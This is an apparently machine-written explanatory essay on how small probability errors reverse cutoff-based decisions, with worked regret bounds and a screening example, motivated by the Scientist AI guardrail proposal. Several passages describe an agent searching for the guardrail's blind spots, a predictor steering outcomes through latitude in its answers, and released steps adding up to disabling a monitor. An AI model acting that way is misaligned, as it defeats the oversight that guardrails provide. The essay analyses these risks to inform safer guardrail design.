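# How small errors in predicted probabilities change the decisions that rest on them

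## Predictions, cutoffs and distortions

A guardrail is a component that allows or blocks the actions another system, such as an AI agent, proposes to take. Suppose a guardrail blocks every action whose estimated probability of harm is 1% or more. If the evidence supports an estimate of 1.1% for an action but the guardrail receives 0.9%, it allows an action it should have blocked. The same error of 0.2 percentage points would not have changed the decision if the guardrail had received 20.0% instead of 20.2%.

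Many decisions depend on whether a predicted probability is above a cutoff. A doctor prescribes a preventive drug when a patient's estimated risk of a heart attack is high enough, and a bank declines a loan when the estimated chance of default is too high. Each turns a number between 0 and 1 into one of two actions, so a slight error in the number leaves most decisions unchanged and reverses a few. How many decisions such errors reverse, and how much harm that does, depends on where the errors fall as well as how large they are.

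### The basic terms

The *reference probability*, p, is the probability that the available evidence supports, and it is the standard for judging a prediction. In the opening case p is 1.1%. The *predicted probability*, q, is the number the predictor reports, here 0.9%. The *distortion* is the difference between q and p, whether it comes from accident or systematic bias, and here it is 0.2 percentage points downwards. The *cutoff*, c, is the probability at which the decision changes, here 1%. A *reversed decision* occurs when q and p lie on opposite sides of c.

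A reference probability p does not determine how a single case will turn out. Of a hundred actions with p = 1.1%, about ninety-nine will do no harm, but releasing any of them is still the wrong decision on the evidence. p can also differ from the long-run frequency of harm. If the evidence is misleading, p is misleading too, and even a predictor with no distortion would reproduce the error. Approximating p more closely would not correct this error, because it comes from the evidence.

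Developers commonly train and score predictors with *log loss*, a penalty equal to −log of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.9% receives a penalty of 4.71 if harm follows and 0.009 if it does not. Log loss is useful because the average penalty is lowest when q equals p, so a predictor can do no better than to report p. But the average rises very slowly near that minimum. For the action with p = 1.1%, the average log loss is 0.06055 if the predictor reports 1.1% and 0.06076 if it reports 0.9%. This error reverses the decision but adds only about 0.0002 to the average loss, so a training run that stops slightly short of the minimum can easily leave it in place.

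The *log-odds* of a probability, log(p/(1−p)), spread out small probabilities that are close together on the ordinary scale. A probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.6, and 0.01% has log-odds of −9.2. These probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but in log-odds they are about as far apart as 1% and 50%.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor gives 0.9% to each of 1,000 actions, it is calibrated if about nine of them turn out harmful. Because calibration is a property of groups, a calibrated predictor can still make the opening error on individual actions. If half of those 1,000 actions have p = 1.1% and the other half have p = 0.7%, the expected number of harmful actions is nine. The predictor then passes the calibration check, but the guardrail has wrongly released the 500 actions with p = 1.1%.

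### The Scientist AI proposal

Much of the interest in these questions comes from a proposal to use such a predictor to control what AI agents may do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that current training methods can give AI agents unintended goals, and that a guardrail with goals of its own would be a poor check on them. They propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no preferences about what happens. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the work, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build this system and is its scientific director.

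The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data and weights them by the *Bayesian posterior*. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability, which is higher for shorter theories, multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions with those weights. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one implies that a proposed action is harmful. Ordinary training can produce a model that confidently predicts according to either theory alone. Averaging includes both, so the estimated probability of harm stays well above zero.

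To use the system as a guardrail, one has it generate the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them. If the estimate is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. In the terms above, the posterior probability of harm is p, the network's output is q and the threshold is c. (The successor paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, states the refusal rule in log-odds, as a limit on how much releasing an answer raises the risk compared with withholding it.)

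No computer can average over every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the result. The training objective has a single minimum, at which q equals p for every question, and more computation should bring the network closer to it. In practice no network reaches it, and Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, that neural networks are "always going to make mistakes". Bengio and colleagues describe two kinds of error. Training may miss a theory altogether, as a surveyor with only an altimeter may miss a mountain. Or it may find the theory but get some details slightly wrong, which they expect to be easier to cope with because established methods exist for estimating such errors.

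The 2026 paper assumes that, as training goes on, the share of questions on which q and p differ by more than some tolerance falls towards zero, and that the tolerance shrinks as well. Whenever training actually stops, the size of the tolerance is unknown, and so are the questions on which the error exceeds it. Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative margins to allow for the error, but leave measuring it to future work. A tolerance of half a percentage point would be excellent for forecasting elections, but at a cutoff of 1% it would let a predictor report 0.9% for an action whose reference probability is 1.4%.

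The question is also more pressing for this proposal than for a weather forecast because the safety of the design depends on the predictor having no latitude in its answers. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that if several answers to a question were equally correct, a hidden process inside the network could choose among them to influence events. They are concerned with questions whose premises contradict each other, which leaves the conditional probability undefined, and they propose refusing such questions. Residual error creates similar latitude, because many different networks come about equally close to the minimum of the training objective and do not all give the same answers near the cutoff. Someone needs to estimate how much influence over decisions this latitude allows.

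The existing safety case partly addresses this problem. Its central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm. The public summary, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), lists what the argument leaves out, including deliberate misuse by people and one-off honest mistakes. Such a mistake could still cause a guardrail to release a dangerous action. There are also no error rates from a finished system yet. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers in Montreal were still building the Scientist AI. For now, the useful question is how an error of a given size and kind would affect the decisions.

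### Four kinds of distortion

The kind matters because errors with the same average size can have very different patterns.

*Random noise* is error that follows no pattern from one case to the next. A network's random starting point and the random order of its training examples both contribute to it. Noise turns some estimates of 1.1% into 0.9% and some of 0.9% into 1.1%, so the guardrail releases a few actions that it should refuse and refuses a few that it should release. The total number of refusals may hardly change, but the errors do not cancel, because each reversed decision, in either direction, is worse than the one it replaced.

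A *uniform shift* moves every prediction in the same direction by the same amount, most naturally on the log-odds scale. A downward shift of 0.2 turns 1.1% into 0.9% and 20% into 17%. This can happen when harmful actions were rarer in the training data than they are in use. If the ratio of harmful to harmless actions in training was about 18% too low, Bayes' rule gives a shift of this size. Every decision this shift reverses is a wrongful release. The decisions match those of an undistorted predictor with the cutoff set at 1.2%, which makes a uniform shift the easiest distortion to tolerate. A calibration check on enough cases will reveal it, and adding one constant to the log-odds removes it.

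An *error concentrated on a few cases* leaves nearly all predictions correct and gets a small number badly wrong. For example, if the network has never found the theory according to which two common solvents react violently, it may give a 0.1% probability of harm to an action that should get 20%, while its predictions about poetry and tax returns are unaffected. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training the predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions, though they expect such questions to become ever rarer. That is reassuring only if nothing is searching for those questions, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Bengio pointed out that an agent trained separately from the guardrail might learn to find the proposals on which the guardrail errs.

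*Coordinated errors* all favour one outcome. Each may be small, and they may be scattered over seemingly unrelated questions, but the decisions they reverse have a combined effect. The 2026 paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot could severely harm many healthy users only if the guardrail misjudged a long series of replies as safe, perhaps a hundred for each of a hundred people. Errors can be coordinated without anything inside the predictor intending the outcome. An unlucky pattern of approximation errors would count, although Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are extremely rare among all the ways a predictor can be wrong.

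Suppose a predictor errs by an average of 0.02 percentage points on 1,000 actions, each with a reference probability of at least 0.1%. If it understates every probability by 0.02 points, the guardrail wrongly releases only actions whose reference probability lies between 1% and 1.02%, if there are any. These are so close to the cutoff that releasing them is hardly worse than refusing them. If the predictor is instead exactly right about 999 actions but gives 0.1% to one whose reference probability is 20.1%, the average error is the same, but the guardrail releases an action with a one-in-five chance of doing harm. The *regret*, meaning the extra expected loss from acting on q instead of p, is negligible in the first case and may be large in the second.

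The harm from prediction errors depends as much on how close the predicted probabilities are to the cutoff as on the errors themselves. With a cutoff of 1%, a uniform shift of 0.2 in log-odds reverses no decisions if every action's probability is either below 0.1% or above 10%, but it can reverse many if thousands of actions are just above 1%.

Regret calculated one action at a time doesn't capture the effect of coordination. Twenty wrongful releases just above the cutoff are twenty slightly bad decisions when they are spread over unrelated tasks. But if they are successive steps of a plan to disable a monitoring system, the harm from each depends on whether the others went through, so adding up the regret from each one understates the damage.

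### The screening example

We can work this out with one invented example, in which a guardrail evaluates a million proposed actions. We know each action's true probability of harm and use it as p, so the quality of the evidence doesn't matter here. Most of the actions are almost certainly safe, a small group is clearly dangerous, and a somewhat larger group has probabilities around the cutoff.

| The screening example | |
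|---|---|
| Actions with a 0.01% probability of harm | 950,000 |
| Actions with probabilities spread evenly from 0.5% to 1.5% | 40,000 |
| Actions with a 20% probability of harm | 10,000 |
| Cost of releasing a harmful action (L) | 99 units |
| Cost of refusing a harmless action (K) | 1 unit |
| Cutoff (c) | 1% |

The other two outcomes, releasing a harmless action and refusing a harmful one, cause no loss. The losses from the two kinds of mistake can be measured in any unit that makes them comparable, such as money or hours of lost work. The cutoff follows from these two losses, so it is not a separate assumption.

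## Deriving the cutoff and the cost of a wrong decision

The 1% cutoff in the screening example comes from comparing two expected costs. Releasing an action with reference probability p costs L if the action does harm and nothing if it does not, an average of pL. Refusing it costs K if the action would have done no harm, an average of (1−p)K. Refusing is cheaper when pL is greater than (1−p)K, which happens when p is greater than K/(K+L). So

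c = K/(K+L),

and with K = 1 and L = 99 the cutoff is 1/100. Only the ratio of the losses matters, since doubling both leaves c unchanged. In odds the rule is simpler still: c/(1−c) = K/L.

Doctors have had the same formula since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is worth its side effects. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write out the derivation in *The threshold model revisited*. If B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who does not, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1+B/H), which equals H/(H+B). Treatment is the protective choice, as refusal is for a guardrail, so H replaces K and B replaces L. The cutoffs vary widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not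 very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

The formula fails when the losses depend on p. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of patients who have had one blood clot and may have another. The "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, so a doctor who uses its risk both as p and to calculate B counts it twice. They instead divide the treatment's harm by the fraction of events it prevents, and treat when the untreated risk is above the result. Suppose an anticoagulant prevents 80% of new clots and causes an equally serious bleed in 2% of patients. Treatment is then worthwhile if the untreated risk of a new clot is above 2.5%.

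### When refusing is itself dangerous

A refusal can do damage whether or not the refused action was harmful, just as anticoagulants endanger everyone who takes them. Suppose an agent manages a hospital's drug pumps and proposes to change a patient's dose. Refusing leaves the patient on the old dose, which may also be wrong. If every refusal adds a cost of r units, the expected cost of refusing is (1−p)K + r, and the cutoff rises to (K+r)/(K+L). With r = 10, the cutoff is 11%. At p = 5%, the guardrail should now release the action, because the expected cost is 4.95 units for releasing it and 10.95 for refusing. If r is 99 or more, refusing never has the lower expected cost.

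The original formula still works if K and L stand for differences. K is the extra cost of refusing a harmless action instead of releasing it, and L is the extra cost of releasing a harmful action instead of refusing it. In the pump example, K is 11 and L is 89, so the cutoff is again 11%. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) derives the cutoff in this general form, with a separate payoff for each of the four combinations of decision and outcome.

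A refusal may also fail to prevent the harm, because the agent may reach the same result by another route. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis*, extend the medical cutoff to treatments that sometimes fail in a similar way. If refusing prevents the harm only half the time, L falls to 49.5 and the cutoff rises to about 2%. A developer who assumes that refusals have no drawbacks and always work will set the cutoff too low.

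The loss from declining to act depends on what happens next. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes two ways to score an agent that declines: give it a fixed penalty, or score the decision made in its place, for example by a human or a larger model. Losses can also differ from case to case. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment causes a greater loss when the patient is severely ill, which lowers the cutoff for that patient. A single cutoff for all actions, as in the screening example, is right only if the ratio of K to L is the same for all of them.

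### The regret of a reversed decision

The regret of choosing the wrong action is the difference between the two expected costs:

|pL − (1−p)K| = |p(K+L) − K| = (K+L)|p−c|.

In the screening example K+L is 100, so each percentage point between p and the cutoff adds one unit of regret.

| Reference probability | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of refusing | Regret of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
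| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 1.05% | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 19.8 | 0.8 | 19 |

Wrongly releasing the action at 20% causes 380 times as much regret as wrongly releasing the one at 1.05%. The predicted probability affects regret only through which side of the cutoff it falls on. Whether the predictor reports 0.9% or 0.0001% for the action at 20%, the guardrail releases it and the regret is 19 units. Regret is also lopsided when the cutoff is low. Here it is at most 1 unit for a needless refusal but can reach 99 for a wrongful release.

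The expected cost does not jump at the cutoff, even though the decision changes there. At p = 0.99% the guardrail should release the action, at an expected cost of 0.98 units, and at 1.01% it should refuse it, at an expected cost of 0.99. At exactly 1% the two choices have the same expected cost. The decisions that a small error in p can most easily reverse are therefore the ones that matter least on average. However, releasing an action at 1.05% usually costs nothing and about once in 95 times costs 99 units, while refusing it costs 1 unit almost every time. An operator whom a single loss of 99 units would ruin should not treat these choices as nearly equal, because for that operator L is higher than 99 and the cutoff should be lower than 1%.

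A distortion reverses a decision only if it carries the prediction from p to the other side of c, so it must be at least |p−c|. The regret in any one case is therefore at most (K+L)|q−p|. Averaging over all cases gives a simple bound:

average regret ≤ (K+L) × average |q−p|.

If the average distortion in the screening example is 0.02 percentage points, the average regret is at most 0.02 units per action. Errors concentrated on a few cases can cause nearly this much regret. The earlier predictor that badly misjudged one action in 1,000 causes a regret of 19.1 units per 1,000 actions, or 0.0191 units per action. A predictor that understates every probability by 0.02 percentage points comes close to the limit only if nearly all the actions have probabilities just above the cutoff.

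The bound holds wherever the reference probabilities lie, so it is easy to use but often far too pessimistic. It also requires averaging over the actions the guardrail will judge, including any that an agent picked because the predictor misjudges them.

### The smallest change that alters the choice

Operations researchers have long asked how wrong a probability would have to be before a different action became best. Isaacs (1963), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, derived a formula for a decision's sensitivity to errors in subjective probabilities. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968) re-examined the problem in a paper with the same main title. They outlined six ways to help decision-makers who are not satisfied with their probability estimates. One is to calculate the smallest change in the estimates that would alter the best choice, and they gave an iterative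 algorithm for this.

With two actions and one uncertain event, the smallest change in the prediction that would reverse the decision is its distance from the cutoff, |q−c|, so no algorithm is needed to find it. If the cutoff is 1%, a prediction of 1.05% is 0.05 points from a reversal and a prediction of 20% is 19 points from one. An operator can calculate this distance for every decision without knowing p.

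A third action adds another cutoff. Suppose the guardrail can also send an action to a human reviewer, who always decides correctly and costs 0.9 units per case. Releasing then has the lowest expected cost below 0.91%, review from 0.91% to 10%, and refusing above 10%. Similarly, in Pauker and Kassirer's second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the doctor withholds treatment below one cutoff, treats above another and orders a test in between. To find the smallest change in the prediction that would alter the decision, one compares the best action with each of the others. At a prediction of 1.05%, review is best. Releasing becomes better if the prediction falls by 0.14 percentage points, and refusing becomes better if it rises by nearly 9, so the smallest change is 0.14 points. The old cutoff of 1% no longer matters, because review is the best action there.

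When there are more than two outcomes, which outcome's probability is wrong matters as much as the size of the error. Suppose minor harm costs 9 units, severe harm costs 999, and refusing a harmless action still costs 1. The predictor gives a proposed action a 5% chance of minor harm and a 0.01% chance of severe harm. Releasing it costs 0.55 units on average and refusing it costs 0.95, so the guardrail releases it. The decision would reverse if the chance of minor harm were 4 percentage points higher, or if the chance of severe harm were just 0.04 points higher. An operator who calls this decision robust to 3-point errors is therefore overlooking severe harm, where an error of that size is far more than enough to reverse it.

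The smallest change in the probabilities that would reverse a decision shows how easily the decision could be wrong, but not how much would be lost if it were. *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution* adapts the method of Fishburn and colleagues to find the nearest probabilities at which switching would be better by a fixed amount. For example, a guardrail that can only release or refuse will refuse an action with a predicted probability of 1.05%. If the reference probability is 0.99%, releasing would have been better, but only by 0.01 units. For releasing to be better by half a unit, the reference probability would have to be 0.5%, which is 0.55 percentage points below the prediction.

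### The flat maximum

Winterfeldt and Edwards concluded that the curve of expected payoff against the cutoff is nearly level around its peak, so a cutoff some way from the best one does almost as well. They wrote that researchers had rediscovered this flat maximum "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". They warned psychologists who paid people for correct answers in perception experiments that such payments barely penalise carelessness.

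The curve is flat near the best cutoff because a small misplacement changes few decisions and adds little regret to each. Suppose the reference probabilities are evenly distributed from 0 to 1, and a decision-maker uses a cutoff t instead of c. This changes only the decisions with probabilities between t and c, and their average regret is (K+L)|t−c|/2. The expected loss is therefore (K+L)(t−c)²/2, so halving the misplacement cuts the loss to a quarter. Winterfeldt and Edwards considered the case in which a right answer earns one cent and a wrong one earns nothing. The best cutoff is then one half, and any cutoff from one quarter to three quarters loses at most about 8% of the best possible earnings. Even someone who picks a new cutoff at random for every trial loses no more than 12%. They concluded that getting probabilities and payoffs exactly right is unimportant. *The Flat Maximum Effect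 and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) presents this as good news for developers, who can choose whichever model is cheapest to build and use.

This reassurance may not fully extend to a guardrail, because the 8% figure depends partly on the choice of zero and even more on the two mistakes being equally bad. If we count the same payoffs as losses from a perfect score, the average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.3125 cents, an increase of a quarter. With the unequal costs of the screening example and evenly distributed probabilities, moving the cutoff from 1% to 25% raises the expected cost from about 0.5 to 3.4 units per action. Winterfeldt and Edwards acknowledge that a small percentage can amount to a large sum, since 1% of a billion-dollar decision is ten million dollars.

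They also considered uneven distributions, and found that the curve becomes even flatter if most cases are either close to the cutoff or far from it. A wrong cutoff does more harm when many cases fall between it and the right one. In the screening example, raising the cutoff from 1% to 19% wrongly releases only the actions between 1% and 1.5%, at a regret of at most half a unit each. Raising it to 21% also releases the 10,000 actions at 20%, at a regret of 19 units each. An operator who had tried every cutoff up to 19% would have seen a nearly flat curve, with no sign that regret rises sharply once the cutoff passes 20%.

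The argument justifies not worrying about whether a cutoff should be 1% or 1.1%. But it applies only to misplaced cutoffs, not to large errors in the predictions. If a predictor reports 0.1% for an action when the true probability is 20%, releasing that action is far from the best choice, even if the cutoff is exactly right.

### Misjudged costs

In practice, people have to estimate K and L, and their estimates differ. For example, they disagree about when to recommend tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) report in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that an older standard recommends it above a risk of 1.66%, while the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends it above 3%. Others use 2%. By the cutoff formula, a cutoff of 1.66% implies that missing a case is about 59 times as bad as treating a woman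 needlessly, and a cutoff of 3% implies that it is about 32 times as bad.

An error in the costs has the same effect on decisions as a uniform shift of the predictions, because c/(1−c) = K/L and the log-odds of the cutoff are therefore log(K/L). If an operator puts L at 81 instead of 99, the cutoff rises to 1.22%, an increase of 0.2 in log-odds, and the decisions are the same as under the earlier downward shift of 0.2. The regret still depends on the true costs, so the regret from each wrongful release is at most 0.22 units. The disagreement over tamoxifen amounts to a shift of 0.6.

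Errors in the costs and errors in the predictions have the same effect on decisions, so they can cancel out. A predictor that is 0.2 too low makes the right decisions if the operator overestimates L by 22%. An observer who sees only which actions the guardrail released cannot tell whether the costs or the predictions are wrong. The distinction matters when someone corrects only one of the errors, or when a second user applies the same predictions with a different cutoff.

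### Log loss as a sum over cutoffs

The developers of a predictor often do not know which cutoffs its users will choose, but log loss in effect accounts for all of them. Log loss is a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the predictor reports p. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) showed that a proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of the losses from two-action decisions at every possible cutoff. Flores and colleagues trace the idea to a 1966 paper by Shuford and others.

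Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, builds up the result from single decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella. Consider a decision with cutoff t, and choose units in which K+L = 1, so that K is t and L is 1−t. If harm occurs, a prediction q has cost 1−t at every cutoff above q, because users with those cutoffs released the action. If no harm occurs, it has cost t at every cutoff below q, because those users refused it. Now give each cutoff the weight 1/(t(1−t)) and add up the losses:

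if harm occurs, ∫ from q to 1 of (1−t)/(t(1−t)) dt = ∫ from q to 1 of dt/t = −log q;

if no harm occurs, ∫ from 0 to q of t/(t(1−t)) dt = ∫ from 0 to q of dt/(1−t) = −log(1−q).

These are the penalties that log loss assigns. A constant weight of 2 instead gives the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of methods for combining forecasts, confirms the identity for log loss numerically. For each method, the weighted sum over cutoffs matched, to four decimal places, the gap in log loss between that method and an ideal forecaster.

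The weights determine how much a score depends on decisions at low cutoffs. Log loss weights cutoffs evenly on the log-odds scale, so those from 0.5% to 1.5% count as much as those from 36.5% to 63.5%. The Brier score gives cutoffs from 0.5% to 1.5% only 1% of the total weight. Log loss is therefore better than the Brier score for training a guardrail with a cutoff of 1%, but most of what it measures is still irrelevant to that guardrail's decisions. Levinstein gives a similar warning about extremely small probabilities. Someone insuring a house cares whether the chance of fire is 1% or 0.01%, but hardly cares whether it is one in a million or one in ten million. Log loss still gives weight to the difference between those last two.

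A model can therefore have a low total and still do badly at one cutoff. The error in the opening example, reporting 0.9% instead of 1.1%, adds only 0.0002 to the expected log loss, all of it from cutoffs between those two values, but its regret at a cutoff of 1% is 0.1 units. Reporting 30% for an action whose true probability is 20% adds about 0.026, more than a hundred times as much, but doesn't change the guardrail's decision. If training removes the second error and introduces the first, log loss will improve even though the guardrail makes worse decisions.

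Flores and colleagues found such a reversal in real data. Using records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, they compared four models that predict breast cancer, including one they had trained to focus on a cutoff of 2%. That model had the worst overall log loss, 0.193 against 0.155 or 0.156 for the others. But when they averaged losses only over cutoffs from 1.66% to 3%, the range in the tamoxifen recommendations, it was the best, with 0.0123 against 0.0153. A hospital that chose by overall log loss would have rejected the model most useful for prescribing the drug.

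Training on the loss at a single cutoff would create a different problem. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this loss depends only on which side of the cutoff a prediction falls. With a cutoff of 1%, a predictor would do just as well by reporting 2% as 90% for an action that is almost certain to do harm. Its predictions would then be useless to anyone with a different cutoff, including the same operator after revising K or L.

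## Counting the cases near the cutoff

The bound based on average distortion does not depend on where the reference probabilities lie. Suppose we know only that no distortion in the screening example exceeds 0.1 percentage points. The bound then allows a regret of 0.1 units per action, or 100,000 units for the million actions. But a distortion of that size can reverse a decision only if the reference probability is between 0.9% and 1.1%, and only 8,000 actions are in that range. Even if the guardrail got all 8,000 wrong, the total regret would be 400 units.

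### The margin condition

A *margin condition* limits how many cases can lie close to the cutoff. It holds if there are constants C and α such that, for every distance t,

share of cases with 0 < |p−c| ≤ t is at most C·t^α.

*Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) gives this definition for a cutoff of one half, which is right when both mistakes are equally bad. The definition also works for any other cutoff c. It leaves out cases where p equals c because both choices then have the same expected loss.

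The exponent α describes how quickly cases thin out towards the cutoff. If α is 0, the condition rules nothing out, since C = 1 always satisfies it. If α is 1, halving the distance from the cutoff halves the permitted share of cases, which fits cases spread fairly evenly on both sides. If α is 2, halving the distance cuts the permitted share to a quarter, so cases become rare near the cutoff. If α is very large, there are hardly any cases nearby, and statisticians write α = ∞ when a gap around the cutoff contains none. Distortions smaller than the gap then reverse no decisions. An agent that keeps revising its proposals until they just pass would fill such a gap with cases.

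In the screening example, 40,000 actions are spread evenly over one percentage point, with the cutoff in the middle. The share within t of the cutoff is 8t, with t written as a fraction, so α = 1 and C = 8. These constants work until t reaches 0.99 points, when the 950,000 actions at 0.01% come within range. To cover every t, C would have to be 100, which would make the condition much less informative. Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, require the condition only up to some maximum distance, which is enough as long as no distortion exceeds that distance.

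### From the condition to a bound on regret

Audibert and Tsybakov study *plug-in classifiers*, which estimate a probability and compare it with a cutoff, as a guardrail does. Their argument is short. Since a reversal requires a distortion of at least |p−c|, a predictor whose distortions never exceed δ can reverse only decisions within δ of the cutoff. By the margin condition, these make up at most C·δ^α of all cases. Each has a regret of at most (K+L)δ. Multiplying the two gives

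average regret ≤ (K+L) × C × δ^(1+α).

Halving δ halves the bound when α = 0, cuts it to a quarter when α = 1, and cuts it to an eighth when α = 2. The reduction for α = 1 is the same as with a misplaced cutoff.

Most predictors make a few errors much larger than the rest, so Audibert and Tsybakov also give a version that allows for them. They choose any δ, apply the argument above to the distortions up to that size, and add a second term for the larger ones:

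average regret ≤ (K+L) × C × δ^(1+α) + (K+L) × average of |q−p|, counting only distortions above δ.

The margin condition does nothing to reduce the second term. A large distortion can reverse a decision however far p is from the cutoff.

Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, also bound regret by the largest error in the estimated probability, but for a wide range of performance measures. They point out that accuracy is uninformative when one outcome is rare. In the screening example, a useless guardrail that released everything would still classify 99.75% of the actions correctly.

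### What a uniform distortion costs

Suppose the predictor understates the risk of all 40,000 actions around the cutoff by 0.1 percentage points and is exactly right about the others. The guardrail now releases the 4,000 actions with reference probabilities between 1% and 1.1%. Their average probability of harm is 1.05%, so about 42 do harm, losing 4,158 units. Refusing all 4,000 would have lost 3,958 units by blocking harmless actions. The regret is the difference, 200 units.

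If the predictor understates the risks by 0.2 points instead, the guardrail wrongly releases 8,000 actions, of which about 88 do harm. The regret is 800 units, four times as much, as expected with α = 1. Even a guardrail with perfect predictions would have an expected loss of about 52,000 units, so the two distortions raise the total by 0.4% and 1.5%.

When the largest distortion is 0.1 points, the bound is 800 units, four times the actual regret. It counts cases on both sides of the cutoff, although understatement reverses decisions only for those above it. It also treats every reversed case as 0.1 points from the cutoff, when the average distance is half that. If we know the density f of cases at the cutoff, we can estimate the regret more closely. A small uniform shift δ produces a regret of (K+L)·f·δ²/2 per action, and with f = 4 this gives exactly 200 units for the million.

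Random noise increases regret about as much as a uniform shift. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives a bound for ordinary classification in which systematic bias and random noise are each raised to the power 1+α. In the screening example, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 points to every probability around the cutoff reverses about 3,200 decisions, half of them releases and half refusals, and the regret is again 200 units. An operator who monitored only the total number of refusals would notice the uniform shift but miss the noise.

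### Ten hidden actions

Now suppose the predictor is right about everything except ten of the 10,000 actions with a 20% probability of harm, for which it reports 0.1%. The guardrail releases all ten, and we can expect two of them to do harm. Each release has a regret of 19 units, so the total is 190, nearly as much as the total from 4,000 reversals just above the cutoff.

| Distortion | Average size over all actions | Decisions reversed | Expected harms among them | Regret |
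|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 actions understated by 0.1 points | 0.004 points | 4,000 | 42 | 200 |
| 40,000 actions understated by 0.2 points | 0.008 points | 8,000 | 88 | 800 |
| Ten actions at 20% reported as 0.1% | 0.0002 points | 10 | 2 | 190 |

The hidden actions cause almost the same regret as the 0.1-point shift, with a twentieth of the average distortion. Most of the shift is harmless, because 36,000 of the 40,000 understated actions stay on the same side of the cutoff. The distortion of the hidden actions is almost entirely harmful, since 19 of the 19.9 points lie between the true probability and the cutoff. A low average therefore gives little protection if the errors fall where they change decisions. An average estimated from a sample would also usually miss such errors, because a random sample of 1,000 actions has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

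The two-part bound has a term for each problem. If a predictor understates the 40,000 by 0.1 points and also hides the ten, the first term is 800 units and the second is 199, while the actual regret is 390. Further training that halves the ordinary distortions cuts the first term to 200, but the second stays at 199 if the training never corrects the predictions for the ten actions.

The number of harms gives a different impression from the regret. The 0.1-point shift lets through 42 expected harms, compared with two for the hidden actions, but it also releases nearly 4,000 harmless actions that the guardrail would have refused. An operator who doubts that those releases are worth 40 extra harms disagrees with the values of K and L, and should lower the cutoff.

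### When only the average squared error is known

Developers rarely know the largest distortion. They can learn more about the average squared distortion, because for a given set of cases the expected Brier score exceeds it by a fixed amount. Audibert and Tsybakov prove a bound for this situation too, but it is weaker:

average regret ≤ constant × (average squared distortion)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

The proof again divides the cases by their distance from the cutoff. Few cases lie within a distance t of it, so the distortions there add up to little even if they account for all of the squared error. Beyond t, only distortions larger than t can reverse a decision, and these are rare when the average squared distortion is small. The bound comes from choosing t to minimize the sum of the two parts. With α = 1 the exponent is 2/3, so halving every distortion cuts the bound to about 40% of its former value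 instead of a quarter.

For the 0.1-point shift in the screening example, this method gives a bound of about 4,400 units, compared with 800 if we know the largest distortion. Some of the increase is unavoidable, because a developer who knows only the average squared distortion cannot rule out a predictor with much more regret than the shift. For example, suppose a predictor is right except on the roughly 20,000 actions within 0.25 points of the cutoff, and it places each of those just on the wrong side. Its average squared distortion is the same as the shift's, but its regret is about 2,400 units, twelve times as much.

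### How quickly more data reduces regret

Audibert and Tsybakov were mainly interested in learning from examples. They assume n past cases with known outcomes, each described by d numerical features, and a true probability that varies smoothly with the features. A number β measures the smoothness, with higher values for smoother functions. They estimate the probability for a new case by fitting a polynomial to similar past cases. If past cases are reasonably dense wherever new ones can occur, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+d)), and much larger errors are exponentially unlikely. The margin condition raises this to the power 1+α, so regret shrinks at least as fast as

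n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

When d = 4 and β = 2, halving the regret takes 16 times as much data without a margin condition and four times as much with α = 1.

Rates faster than n^(−1/2) are called fast, and this one is fast if αβ > d/2. It is "super-fast", meaning faster than 1/n, if αβ > β + d, because only then does the exponent exceed 1. (The paper gives the condition as αβ > d, which is not sufficient.) If there is a gap around the cutoff, regret falls exponentially with the number of examples.

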